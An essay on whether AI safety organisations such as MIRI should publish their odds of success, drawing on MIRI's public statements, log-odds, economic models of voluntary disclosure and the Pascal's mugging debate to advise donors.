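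A fall in donations after an organisation publishes its odds would also be hard to interpret. Suppose it loses $100,000. If the donors keep the money, using the low odds as an excuse, good causes have lost $100,000. If they give it to a project twice as effective, it does twice as much good. The organisation's accounts would look the same either way, and its managers would have a reason to regret publishing.

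Stories about famous entrepreneurs are weak evidence that candour about the odds does no harm. Jeff Bezos has said he told Amazon's early investors that they would probably lose their money, and Elon Musk has said he gave SpaceX less than a 10% chance of success. Both men told these stories after their companies had succeeded. Musk also paid for much of SpaceX's early work himself, so he had fewer investors to put off.

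Even if both stories are accurate, they leave out founders who gave the same warning and never raised any money. Suppose 1,000 founders warn investors that they will probably fail, and 50 of them get funding. Another 1,000 equally good founders give no warning, and 200 get funding. If one in 50 funded founders becomes famous, there will be one famous founder who gave the warning and four who didn't. The story of the one who did will sound inspiring, although in this example the warning cut a founder's chance of funding by three-quarters.

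### What MIRI has said since 2013

MIRI's leaders have sometimes given numbers, mostly for humanity's chances. According to the *Financial Times*, Soares thought in 2014 that there was a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Bensinger later said that Soares's estimate rose to at least 10% for a time, after a conference in Puerto Rico where some influential people impressed him with their understanding of the problem and their willingness to cooperate. It fell again when the political situation got worse and he decided that those people hadn't understood the problem as well as he had thought.

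| Year | Statement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | "Medium probability" | MIRI succeeds |
| 2014 | 5% (Soares, as paraphrased in the press) | People build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI |
| 2016 | Above 1% (Soares) | MIRI succeeds |
| 2021 | 66% to 98% (five researchers) | AI causes a catastrophe |
| 2022 | "0%", though not literally (Yudkowsky) | Humanity survives |
| 2024 | "Very unlikely" | Policy efforts like MIRI's save humanity |
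| 2025 | "Not hopeless" | People prevent the disaster that MIRI expects by default |

A donor can see from these statements that people at MIRI have become gloomier about the world, but not whether MIRI itself has become a better or worse use of money. Only two of the statements are about MIRI's own success, and neither gives a specific goal or a deadline. The later statements may reflect faster progress in AI more than anything MIRI did.

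MIRI has been more willing to put numbers on when advanced AI will arrive than on its own plans' chance of success. Its 2024 update gave its researchers' average forecasts to a tenth of a year but described the odds of its policy efforts only in words. The update also described a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability that AI would lead to doomsday. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended and was pleased that the discussion had progressed that far. Donors who ask MIRI for its chance of success also want a probability.

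### Measuring progress in log-odds

The "0%" comes from a post that Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022, whose title announced MIRI's new "Death With Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity's prospects were so poor that doubling its chance of survival would only take it from 0% to 0%. He thought people would find it hard to stay motivated by the hope of survival, so he suggested they try to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". He defined dignity as an increase in humanity's log-odds of survival.

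The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If the logarithm has base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit:

log-odds in bits = log₂(p / (1 − p))

One bit therefore changes the probability by very different amounts, depending on where it starts:

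| Chance of survival before | After gaining one bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |

Someone who thinks humanity has a 0.01% chance can still aim to add one bit, which doubles the odds, and consider that a real achievement. If enough people each added a bit, the chance would eventually become large. Ten bits would raise it from 0.01% to about 9%. Yudkowsky warned readers not to expect such gains, because he thought bad surprises would be more common than good ones.

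The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with most of the post's claims about the world but liked the measure. He imagined a great research success that reduced his own estimate of the risk of doom from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The first change is ten times as large in percentage points, but the two are nearly equal in log-odds, at about 1.2 and 1.0 bits. Christiano thought people with very different views of the overall risk could therefore agree more easily on how much a project had helped.

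Another participant compared the problem to opening a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning the first digit provides about 3.3 bits of information, because it rules out nine of ten possibilities. An optimist who thinks there are three dials and a pessimist who thinks there are ten would agree on that figure but disagree about how many more bits they need.

Log-odds also make it possible to rank some projects without an absolute probability of survival, as Yudkowsky had claimed in 2013 that donors could. For a small improvement, the gain in probability is approximately

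gain = p × (1 − p) × 0.69 × bits

where p is humanity's current chance of survival and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose $1 million would add 0.01 bits if a donor gave it to one AI safety group and 0.004 bits if it went to another. At a 50% chance of survival, the gains are about 0.17 and 0.07 percentage points. At a 1% chance, they are about 0.007 and 0.003 points. The first group is 2.5 times as effective in both cases, so a donor choosing between the two doesn't need to know p.

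But a donor who is also considering a malaria charity does need to know humanity's chance. The grant to the first group reduces the risk 25 times as much if that chance is 50% as it does if the chance is 1%, and this difference could easily decide whether the grant is better than buying bed nets. Hurford had this kind of choice in mind when he asked MIRI for its odds. The post also gave no number of bits for any real project, so even a donor who cared only about AI safety couldn't use it to rank groups.

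Trying to maximise average log-odds can also lead to bad choices. One commenter compared a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that is equally likely to leave the chance at 0.1% or 1%. The gamble gives a 0.55% chance overall, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should take it. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so someone maximising average log-odds would refuse. Such a person might even avoid learning about the odds, because the news could lower the average.

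In reply, one person defended log-odds as a short-term guide, while accepting that the long-term goal is still the probability of survival itself. A gambler who expects many more bets shouldn't risk everything on a 51% chance of doubling the money, because bankruptcy would end the game. Someone working on AI safety may likewise do better by collecting small improvements than by staking everything on one scheme.

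### How readers took the "0%"

The date and the title left readers unsure whether Yudkowsky was serious. In the post, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is an April Fools' joke, and Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" He then tells the questioner to decide what to believe by finding out what is true.

In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, Bensinger said that, as far as he knew, only the title and that answer were jokes, and the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. He also said that MIRI hadn't given up on reducing the risk and didn't require its researchers to think in terms of dignity.

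That still didn't tell readers what "0%" meant. One reader had no idea whether Yudkowsky was thinking of 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001, a ten-million-fold range. Bensinger said he would be shocked if the figure were as low as one in a billion. One in 100,000 was far below his own estimate, but it didn't make him suspect a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky could have prevented most of this guesswork by giving a rough range.

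In the post, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that people in his position should gain resources from supporters by exaggerating how much hope there is. If good people lie, he argued, nobody can rely on what they say, and they will be unable to work together when a real opportunity appears. He had also tried for years not to cause panic, and didn't think it had helped. His argument supports being candid about the odds, although he didn't state them.

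The reactions are also some evidence about whether low odds sap people's motivation. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when humanity's chances seemed to be around 50%, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, found the idea of dying with dignity demotivating and depressing, even assuming Yudkowsky was right about the odds. But one commenter felt more motivated by the thought of dying soon, and was considering work on preventing catastrophe instead of a well-paid job.

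These are self-reports in response to a post that combined low odds with talk of death, so they can't show how people would react to a plain "2%". They suggest that the effect varies a lot from person to person. Bensinger advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. An organisation could apply this advice by publishing its estimate and letting its staff think about the work however they liked.

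### Two kinds of donor

In its December appeal, MIRI (2025) asked for $6 million, with $4.4 million to come from donors and $1.6 million from a fund that would match the first donations dollar for dollar. It later reported raising just over $1.8 million and securing all the matching money. The $1.8 million must exclude the match, because donors had to give at least $1.6 million to secure all of it, which would bring the combined total to at least $3.2 million. MIRI therefore received about $3.4 million, or 57% of its target.

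We can't tell from the shortfall whether MIRI would have raised more by publishing its odds. This was its first fundraiser in six years, and it had moved from research to public communication and policy since many of its earlier supporters donated. It also expected to have $10 million in reserve even if nobody donated, enough for about 15 months at its planned spending of $8 million a year. Some donors may have thought other groups needed the money more.

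On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the past several years. The reader assumed that MIRI had withheld most of its work because publishing it could be dangerous, and suggested that MIRI could at least describe the kinds of projects and how many hours they had taken. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, replied that secrecy wasn't the main reason. He said MIRI was asking for money from "only one of the two kinds of donors".

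Sabien had in mind donors who are happy to fund a range of unusual experiments, most of which will fail. He thought donors who want to buy a specific, known product should send less of their money to MIRI. He wanted MIRI to be free to try many strange things that each had a small chance of working, without having to justify every one in detail. He worried that an organisation that had to justify each one would try only projects with short, obvious routes to a result.

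That is a good reason not to demand a long defence of each experiment, but a donor can like risky projects and still want to know the odds. Suppose MIRI plans 20 independent experiments. Nearly all of them will fail whether each has a 5% or a 0.5% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% in the first case and about 10% in the second. MIRI could publish one estimate for the whole set and still choose the experiments freely.

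The reader replied that other organisations, such as Rethink Priorities, also change their projects often and still have to answer such questions from funders. Sabien then gave his own opinion of MIRI's record. He considered its work on the theory of rational agents and the 2025 book clear successes. He thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but produced essentially nothing.

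He also said that people at MIRI tell each other how likely a project is to work, and that when they do, "we seem to be actually pretty calibrated". Donors can't check that without seeing the estimates.

Open Philanthropy and GiveWell have already published this kind of record for their grants. A safety organisation has fewer projects and more reason to worry about its reputation, but it could begin with projects that have ended. If MIRI wrote down its estimates before those projects started, it could publish them next to the results. That couldn't demotivate anyone working on the projects, because the work would already be over. MIRI could leave out any projects that were still dangerous to describe, as long as it said how many it had left out.

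## What a donor can infer when no estimate is given

An organisation may publish no probability of success because the odds are terrible, because nobody has worked them out, or because the staff have an estimate they would rather not discuss. A donor still has to decide what to believe about the organisation. Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows a product's quality, the buyer doesn't, and the seller chooses how much to reveal.

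### Why silence can mean the worst

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but may state only a minimum or leave the box unlabelled. A buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. For the same reason, the buyer should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty.

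The same reasoning applies to chances of success. Suppose that organisations' chances are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and that each organisation knows its own chance, can prove it and can publish it for free.

1. If nobody publishes, donors assume the average, 10%. Every organisation with better odds than that gains by publishing.
2. Once those have published, the silent ones have odds between 0% and 10%, so donors assume 5%. Organisations between 5% and 10% now gain by publishing.
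3. Donors then assume 2.5%, and the organisations above 2.5% publish.

After ten rounds, donors would put a silent organisation's chance of success below 0.01%. Economists call this process unravelling. It can't stop partway, because donors' estimate is the average for all the organisations still silent. The best of them is always above that average, so it gains by publishing. An organisation that foresees the whole sequence will publish at the start, unless its chance of success is zero.

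Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman may hide any of them or describe them vaguely, but can't misreport them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by revealing everything. Milgrom had to rule out one other outcome, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman therefore makes only useless ones. He thought it unreasonable to expect a buyer to ignore precise and relevant information.

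He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Similarly, if an annual report has room for only three achievements, a donor can infer that the projects it leaves out were probably no more successful than the weakest of the three.

By this logic, a donor should interpret a vague statement in the way least favourable to the organisation. When Soares said in 2016 that MIRI's chance of success was above 1%, a donor as sceptical as Grossman's apple buyer would have taken this to mean 1%. That would be unfair to Soares, who was answering a question about a very uncertain event and had no way to prove a higher figure. How sceptical a donor should be depends on how closely the organisation's situation matches the argument's assumptions.

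### How much silence reveals when the assumptions fail

The next three calculations use the same range, 0% to 20%, so a donor who knows nothing else about an organisation should expect a 10% chance of success. The numbers are invented and illustrate only how large each effect can be.

Some organisations may have no estimate to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its earnings. In his model, which Smith sets out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a manager sometimes has no information and no way to prove that, so buyers of the firm's shares have no reason to assume the worst about every silent manager. But as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains, sellers with bad enough news can then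 pass for sellers with no news.

Suppose half of all organisations have no estimate. Call T the level of odds below which an organisation with an estimate stays silent. An organisation exactly at T gains nothing by publishing, so T must equal what donors assume about silent organisations. Of every 100 organisations, 50 have no estimate, and their true odds average 10%. Of the other 50, a fraction T/20 are below T, and their odds average T/2. Therefore

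T = (50 × 10 + 50 × T/20 × T/2) / (50 + 50 × T/20)

which simplifies to T² + 40T − 400 = 0. The positive solution is T = √800 − 20, or about 8.3%. To check it, about 21 organisations with estimates are below 8.3%, and they average about 4.1%. Averaging these 21 with the 50 that have no estimate gives (50 × 10 + 21 × 4.1)/71, which is again about 8.3%.

A donor should lower the estimate only slightly, from 10% to 8.3%, for an organisation that publishes none, because about seven in ten of these silent organisations have no estimate and the rest are hiding a poor one. If only 10% of all organisations had no estimate, a donor should infer 4.8% from silence, and if only 1% had none, 1.8%. So even a few organisations without estimates keep donors from inferring the worst about silent ones with very low odds.

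Publishing may also have a cost. Smith attributes this model to Verrecchia, who published it in 1983. For a safety organisation, the cost could come from staff time, misquotation or any of the other drawbacks that MIRI's staff and supporters raised. Suppose every organisation has an estimate, but publishing it is as unwelcome as a fall of 3 percentage points in what donors believe. An organisation at the threshold must do equally well either way. It gets T − 3 by publishing, and by staying silent it gets the average of everyone below T, which is T/2:

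T − 3 = T/2, so T = 6

Organisations with less than a 6% chance of success don't publish an estimate, so a donor who sees no estimate should infer a 3% chance. An organisation with a 5% chance would get 5 − 3 = 2 by publishing, which is less than the 3 it gets by staying silent. One with a 7% chance would get 7 − 3 = 4, so it publishes.

Smith points out that the firms in this model would do better if they could all commit never to disclose. In the example, the 70% of organisations that publish have average odds of 13%, or 10% after the cost, and donors put the other 30% at 3%. The average across all organisations, after the cost, is 7.9%, compared with 10% if nobody published. Organisations might therefore welcome a shared custom of not publishing, even though donors would be less able to tell them apart. If publishing cost 10 points or more, nobody would do it, and donors could infer nothing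 from a missing estimate.

In both of these examples, the organisations with the best odds publish, but they might not if they feared looking arrogant. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which very good news leads another party to act against the firm, so the firm may disclose only moderate news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) covers a related difficulty, that of senders who don't know what their audience wants. A figure of 18% might attract a donor who wants results and repel one who thinks it conceited. An organisation that can't predict which kind of donor will read its estimate may prefer to publish nothing.

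Suppose publishing still costs 3 points, but organisations with odds above 15% also stay silent. The silent ones are now everyone below T and everyone from 15% to 20%. The lower group covers T points of the range and averages T/2, while the upper group covers 5 points and averages 17.5%:

T − 3 = (T × T/2 + 5 × 17.5) / (T + 5)

This simplifies to T² + 4T − 205 = 0, so T = √209 − 2, or about 12.5%. When an organisation gives no estimate, a donor should infer a chance of success of about 9.5%, almost the same as before noticing the silence. The threshold has more than doubled because organisations with middling odds can now stay silent and benefit from being grouped with the best ones.

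This result holds only if organisations strongly fear seeming arrogant. An organisation with a 20% chance would get 17 points by publishing and about 9.5 by staying silent, so embarrassment would have to take away at least another 7.5 points before it chose silence. The silent organisations' chances also vary widely around the average. About 29% of them have a chance above 15%, while the rest average about 6%.

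| Assumption | Who stays silent | Share silent | What a donor should infer from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has an estimate and can publish it for nothing | Only organisations with no chance | Almost none | 0% |
| Half have no estimate | Those with none, and those below 8.3% | 71% | 8.3% |
| Publishing costs 3 points | Those below 6% | 30% | 3% |
| Publishing costs 3 points, and the most confident fear seeming arrogant | Those below 12.5% or above 15% | 87% | 9.5% |

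The starting range matters at least as much as the reason for silence. If true odds ran from 0% to 2% instead, and half of organisations had no estimate, a donor should infer 0.83%. Two donors who start from these two ranges will differ by a factor of ten before they consider why an organisation is silent. In the last three rows of the table, silence changes the estimate by at most a little more than a factor of three.

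### Estimates that nobody can check

All these models assume that a seller who reveals something can prove it. Grossman's example of a claim a buyer can easily check was the weight of a diamond. He contrasted it with a doctor's claim, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is hard to check because nobody knows exactly what "best" means.

Nobody can verify an organisation's claim about its chance of preventing a catastrophe when it makes the claim, and one success or failure would hardly verify it later. An organisation with a 2% chance can therefore claim 15%. Suppose 5 organisations really have a 15% chance and say so, while 15 others, whose chances average 5%, make the same claim. A donor who can't distinguish them should treat each claim of 15% as the average for all 20 organisations, which is (5 × 15 + 15 × 5)/20, or 7.5%.

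Honest organisations gain much less by publishing their odds of success when donors can't verify them, and some may decide it isn't worth the trouble. Donors should therefore be less suspicious of a safety organisation that won't state its odds than of a jeweller who won't weigh a diamond. An organisation willing to mislead donors would probably have published an impressive number.

Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, acknowledged that his results depended on managers being able to make verifiable announcements. He defended the assumption by noting that managers learn about their firms from reading and drafting budgets. An auditor can inspect a budget. Similarly, a safety organisation may have a dated memo containing its estimate, which a donor could ask to see. The memo would rule out a number invented for the fundraising appeal, and it would be evidence that the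 staff believed the figure at the time, though not that the figure was right.

Grossman also suggested that sellers who can't prove their quality could guarantee a result everyone can observe. A buyer can't easily judge how well a company built a car, but can see whether it breaks down. A good manufacturer can afford a generous warranty because few of its cars will break down. Similarly, a lawyer who takes most of the fee only after winning doesn't have to explain every past case to the client.

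A donor could learn something about an organisation's beliefs by offering it a choice of payments tied to a milestone. A warranty against human extinction wouldn't be useful, because nobody would be left to claim on it. Suppose the organisation can have either $100,000 now, or $60,000 now and $80,000 more if a government uses its work within two years. If it cares only about the average payment, it should choose the second offer when it thinks the milestone has more than a 50% chance. It would expect to lose money by exaggerating its chances and taking the second offer when it thinks they are lower than that.

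This works less well for small charities than for car companies. Grossman's seller had many customers, so it could predict its average warranty cost. An organisation with one project and four salaries to pay might take the $100,000 even if it thought the milestone was 80% likely.

### Whether people are sceptical enough

Unravelling also depends on donors drawing the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game. A sender with private information could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had disclosed. The researchers also asked players for their beliefs, to see whether a mistaken action came from a mistaken belief.

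Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the game didn't fully unravel. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they received repeated feedback.

Donors to long shots get very little feedback on their guesses about an organisation's odds. A buyer who overpays for unlabelled boxes of apples will soon notice, but someone who funds an organisation that gives no estimate may never learn what its odds were. The laboratory condition in which receivers were too trusting is therefore the one that most resembles a donor's situation, although the players weren't donors and knew that the other player had something to hide or reveal.

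A little trust is enough to keep many organisations silent. Go back to the example where everyone has an estimate and can publish it for nothing. Suppose half of donors work out the true average for silent organisations, while the other half always assume 10%. If organisations care about the average belief across all donors, the threshold satisfies

T = (10 + T/2) / 2, so T is about 6.7%

A third of organisations now give no estimate, and their true odds average 3.3%. The trusting donors overestimate these odds by a factor of three. The organisations behave like the senders in the experiment, who withheld as much as the receivers' lack of scepticism allowed.

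Evidence from real companies is more mixed. Smith reports that managers often disclose bad news, and cites Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), who found that models of voluntary disclosure couldn't explain how often managers forecast bad news. In the simple models, a manager cares only about today's share price. Real managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear that shareholders will sue them for hiding a problem. A charity's leaders may also have reasons to be frank, such as wanting donors to make good decisions.

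Outsiders often know that a company has the information it is withholding. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021) found that managers on calls with investors sometimes refuse to answer questions that ask for amounts, places or times. The researchers attributed this to a reluctance to help competitors, so the managers seem to have withheld information rather than lacked it. Investors in a drug company, however, may not know whether it has its trial results yet. A donor should therefore find out whether a safety organisation has an estimate before interpreting its silence.

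### Questions that separate the explanations

A donor can ask how the organisation chooses between its own projects. If staff compare projects by how likely they are to work, they have at least some of the estimates a donor wants. An organisation that says it has never thought about the odds may be telling the truth, but it would say the same if it were hiding a low estimate.

Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, described how bad news from another source can reveal such hiding. When investors learn bad news about a firm this way, its managers sometimes release information showing that things aren't as bad as people fear, which suggests that they had been withholding it. In the example where half of organisations have no estimate, one with a 4% chance stays silent while donors assume 8.3%. If a leaked report convinces donors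 that the chance is only 2%, the organisation gains by publishing its 4%. If the estimate is dated a year earlier, donors will know that the organisation had it while it was silent.

A donor can also check whether the organisation publishes other unflattering facts. Suppose the donor thinks an organisation that gives no estimate is equally likely to be hiding poor odds or to have some other reason. If 20% of organisations that hide poor odds would publish a frank account of a failed project, and 60% of the others would, then reading such an account lowers the probability that the organisation is hiding poor odds from 50% to 25%. This is only moderate evidence, because an organisation might admit to one failed project to make people trust it about everything else.

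When an organisation reliably reports bad news, its silence can be reassuring. *No news is good news* argues this for firms that could be sued for hiding problems. Once the market expects these firms to disclose bad news, it rewards those that have disclosed none. Charities seldom face that kind of lawsuit, but they can create the same expectation by promising to report every missed deadline. A quarter without a report would then suggest that the organisation had met its deadlines, but it would be good news about the odds of success only if the organisation had also promised to report changes in those odds.

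A donor can narrow the explanations further by looking at milestone forecasts. A group that publishes a 70% chance of finishing a tool by December can make estimates and is willing to be wrong in public. If it gives no probability that the tool will prevent a catastrophe, it may think nobody can estimate this, or it may dislike the answer. To find out which, the donor can ask about a step in between, such as the chance that an AI company will use the tool. A group that estimates each step but refuses to multiply the estimates probably dislikes the answer, and the donor can multiply them instead.

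An organisation with no public estimate may be willing to give a range in private. If so, its main objection was to publicity. When the range is wide, such as 1% to 20%, assuming the lowest figure is too harsh if the staff are truly unsure. The donor should ask for their best single estimate and what would raise or lower it. An organisation could exaggerate more easily in private because nobody else will see the claim, so a donor who intends to rely on the figure can ask for it in writing, with a date.

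If an organisation won't give a donor its estimate even in private, that is a worse sign than a public refusal, because fear of being misquoted or of looking arrogant to strangers doesn't explain it. The organisation may still have no estimate, or the number may reveal something about secret research. If neither is true, the donor has good reason to infer that the odds are low.

Finally, a donor can check whether similar organisations publish their odds. If none do, a group's silence only follows the custom, but if nine out of ten do, it needs a better explanation. Any published figures can also help to show which of the earlier examples fits best. In the example with only the 3-point cost, 70% of organisations publish, and their figures run from 6% to 20%. In the example where the most confident organisations fear seeming arrogant, only 13% publish, and their figures all fall between 12.5%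 and 15%. So if several peers have published figures near 20%, fear of seeming arrogant is a poor explanation for another group's silence.

Peers also affect each other's decisions about what to disclose. According to Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, under some conditions people reveal more when others do if hiding information is costly, and less if disclosing it is costly. In the second case, an audience can end up worse off with more people informing it. This applies best to shared questions, such as how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If three groups have already published careful estimates of that, a fourth may reasonably decide that its own isn't worth publishing. But a donor can't learn from the other groups' estimates how competent the fourth group is.

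MIRI's answers to these questions suggest that it isn't hiding bad odds. In the models, a sender wants the audience's estimate to be as high as possible, and an organisation with that aim would not have admitted to a failed research programme or called its own policy efforts "very unlikely to save us". But Sabien says MIRI's staff do estimate the odds of individual projects, so a donor can reasonably ask for those estimates. The lack of a number for MIRI's overall chance of success is only weak evidence about that chance, and a donor will learn more from the words "very unlikely", even though they are vague.

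## Whether small probabilities can carry a funding decision

MIRI called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", which a donor could read as a chance of 1% or one in a million. If the donor multiplies either chance by the number of people alive, perhaps including everyone who might live later, a donation can look like a great bargain. Some people think this is a good reason to give, while others, who often call it a Pascal's mugging, think that any method leading to such a conclusion must be broken.

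### The mugger's offer

Yudkowsky introduced the name "Pascal's mugging" in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. Even the far smaller number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. The mugger's threat is finite, so it is harder to dismiss as a puzzle about infinity.

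The stranger is almost certainly lying. But Solomonoff induction, a formal way of assigning probabilities, halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. A short program can describe 3^^^^3, so the threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky had no solution, though he said he would rather question his grasp of rationality than pay.

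*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will keep the promise. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, against the one he would lose, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

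At the start, he had given the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing back ten times the money, but a much lower chance of bringing back 2,000 times as much, because he doubted the man was that rich. If he had kept lowering the probability at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise would have persuaded him. Instead he gave a single probability for any promise, however generous, so the mugger picked a promise large enough to outweigh it.

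People who compare a donation to this story may mean that the probability is too small to act on, or that somebody made it up. The mugger's offer has both faults, but they don't always go together:

| | Good evidence for the probability | Mostly guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | One vote decides a large national election | The mugger keeps his promise |
| Not tiny | A fair coin lands heads six times in a row (1.6%) | An organisation has a 10% chance of preventing an AI catastrophe |

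Commenting on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader wanted to call only some small probabilities "Pascalian". If astronomers had good statistical reasons to think that a new tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, the reader would take the number at face value.

Another commenter suggested looking for an equally good argument for doing the opposite. For all Pascal knows, an unseen "anti-mugger" will reward him for keeping his wallet. This doesn't fully answer the mugger's argument, because people who promise something are at least slightly more likely to do it than chance would suggest. But the test is useful to donors. If advanced AI were centuries away, for instance, it would be hard to say whether safety research today would help or get in the way.

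### Yudkowsky's alternative

Yudkowsky, who named the problem "Pascal's mugging", refused to multiply tiny probabilities by huge payoffs even when the payoff was human survival, and he doesn't want anyone to use that reasoning to justify supporting MIRI. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he wrote that people who organise their lives around a huge prize at odds of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly fail.

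He thought there should always be something better to do than pursue a project with only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's future. Several technologies could decide that future, including AI, advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology, so another project should have a larger chance of an equally large effect. In the comments he said he was usually fine with ignoring a one-time probability of 0.1%. He considered 10% much too high to ignore in a major strategic decision, but he would still be uncomfortable building his life around it.

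However, there may be no better project. Yudkowsky pointed out in the same post that humanity could find itself facing a global catastrophe. There is no guarantee that any available project has a 10% chance of averting it. By 2022 he was describing humanity's chance of survival as "0%", though not literally. If he meant something like 1 in 2,000, every project's chance of success had become small enough that he would have been willing to ignore it in 2013. A donor who still wanted to reduce the risk would then have to compare small probabilities.

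Suppose a programme needs $100 million and has a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe. If every dollar counts equally, a gift of $1,000 raises the chance of preventing it by one in a million. Yudkowsky doesn't count this as a Pascal's wager, because each dollar has only a small effect in any large effort that either succeeds or fails. He would object if the whole programme had only a tiny chance of success and its supporters used the size of the payoff to cut off discussion of where else the money could go.

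Suppose that another project needs only $1,000 and has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the same catastrophe. The gift reduces the risk by the same amount in either case, yet Yudkowsky would approve of giving to the project with a 10% chance and reject this one. The best defence I can see is that the 10% estimate is easier to argue about. People can ask whether ambitious programmes of that size succeed about one time in ten, but nobody has a record of a million small projects to compare with the other estimate. That defence depends on the quality of the evidence, not on how small the probability is.

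### Fermi's "ten per cent"

Yudkowsky's main example is from the 1930s, when the physicist Leo Szilard was trying to get Enrico Fermi to take nuclear chain reactions seriously, since they would make nuclear weapons possible. Fermi said "Nuts!" Szilard and another physicist, Isidor Rabi, went to ask him why. Fermi told them that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", by which he meant "ten per cent". Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor told him he had a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia.

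Yudkowsky concluded that Fermi should never have said 10%, although the story sounds like a success for multiplying a low probability by a large impact. Nobody had yet produced a chain reaction, but known physics gave no reason to think one unlikely, and only some undiscovered fact could have made it impossible. Yudkowsky suspected that Fermi was playing the solemn doubter and picked a number to match. If Fermi had foreseen Rabi's answer, he might have said 1%, and if he had expected Rabi to object to that too, one in 10,000.

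Yudkowsky admitted that he might be too unkind to Fermi, who was famous for his estimates. Chain reactions turned out to be possible, but that doesn't by itself show that Fermi's 10% estimate was wrong. Yudkowsky's argument about the physics is stronger, but his account of Fermi's motives is a guess.

It is reasonable to worry that people will choose a probability to suit the funding decision they want. Someone can say "one in 10,000" to end a conversation about funding, or "10%" to get a donation. A donor can make this harder by asking for the probability before discussing what it would justify, and by asking what evidence would have led to a different answer.

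Yudkowsky warns against being "half a rationalist", someone who has learned not to chase tiny probabilities but keeps the habits that make probabilities come out tiny, such as listing everything that must go right and none of the alternative routes. Such a person would have ignored Szilard. Yudkowsky therefore rejects any rule that would doom a planet that really was in danger, including a policy of treating every warning of catastrophe as a Pascal's mugging.

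### The chance of making the difference

Supporters of AI safety sometimes reply that their work can't be a Pascal's mugging, because an AI catastrophe is quite likely. In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that this reply fails. In his example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. You don't believe him, but he insists that this isn't a Pascal's mugging, because there is a 50% chance that everyone goes to hell.

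This shouldn't convince anyone, because the decision depends on the chance that handing over the wallet prevents the disaster, not on the 50% chance of the disaster itself. Likewise, the decision to donate depends on the chance that the donation prevents a disaster from AI.

Thornley also disagreed that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging, because he thought an individual's chance of averting catastrophe was too high for that. He argued that the situation is still unsettled and that his readers are at most about four steps of acquaintance away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence them indirectly.

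He gave no number, and the argument is consistent with very different probabilities. Suppose a message has to pass through four people. If each has a 10% chance of passing it on persuasively, it gets through one time in 10,000, and if each has a 1% chance, one time in 100 million. Whoever receives it then has to act on it, and the action has to prevent a catastrophe that nobody else would have prevented. Thornley's comparison was with a stranger who claims to control God's coin, and almost any real project has a higher chance of success than that.

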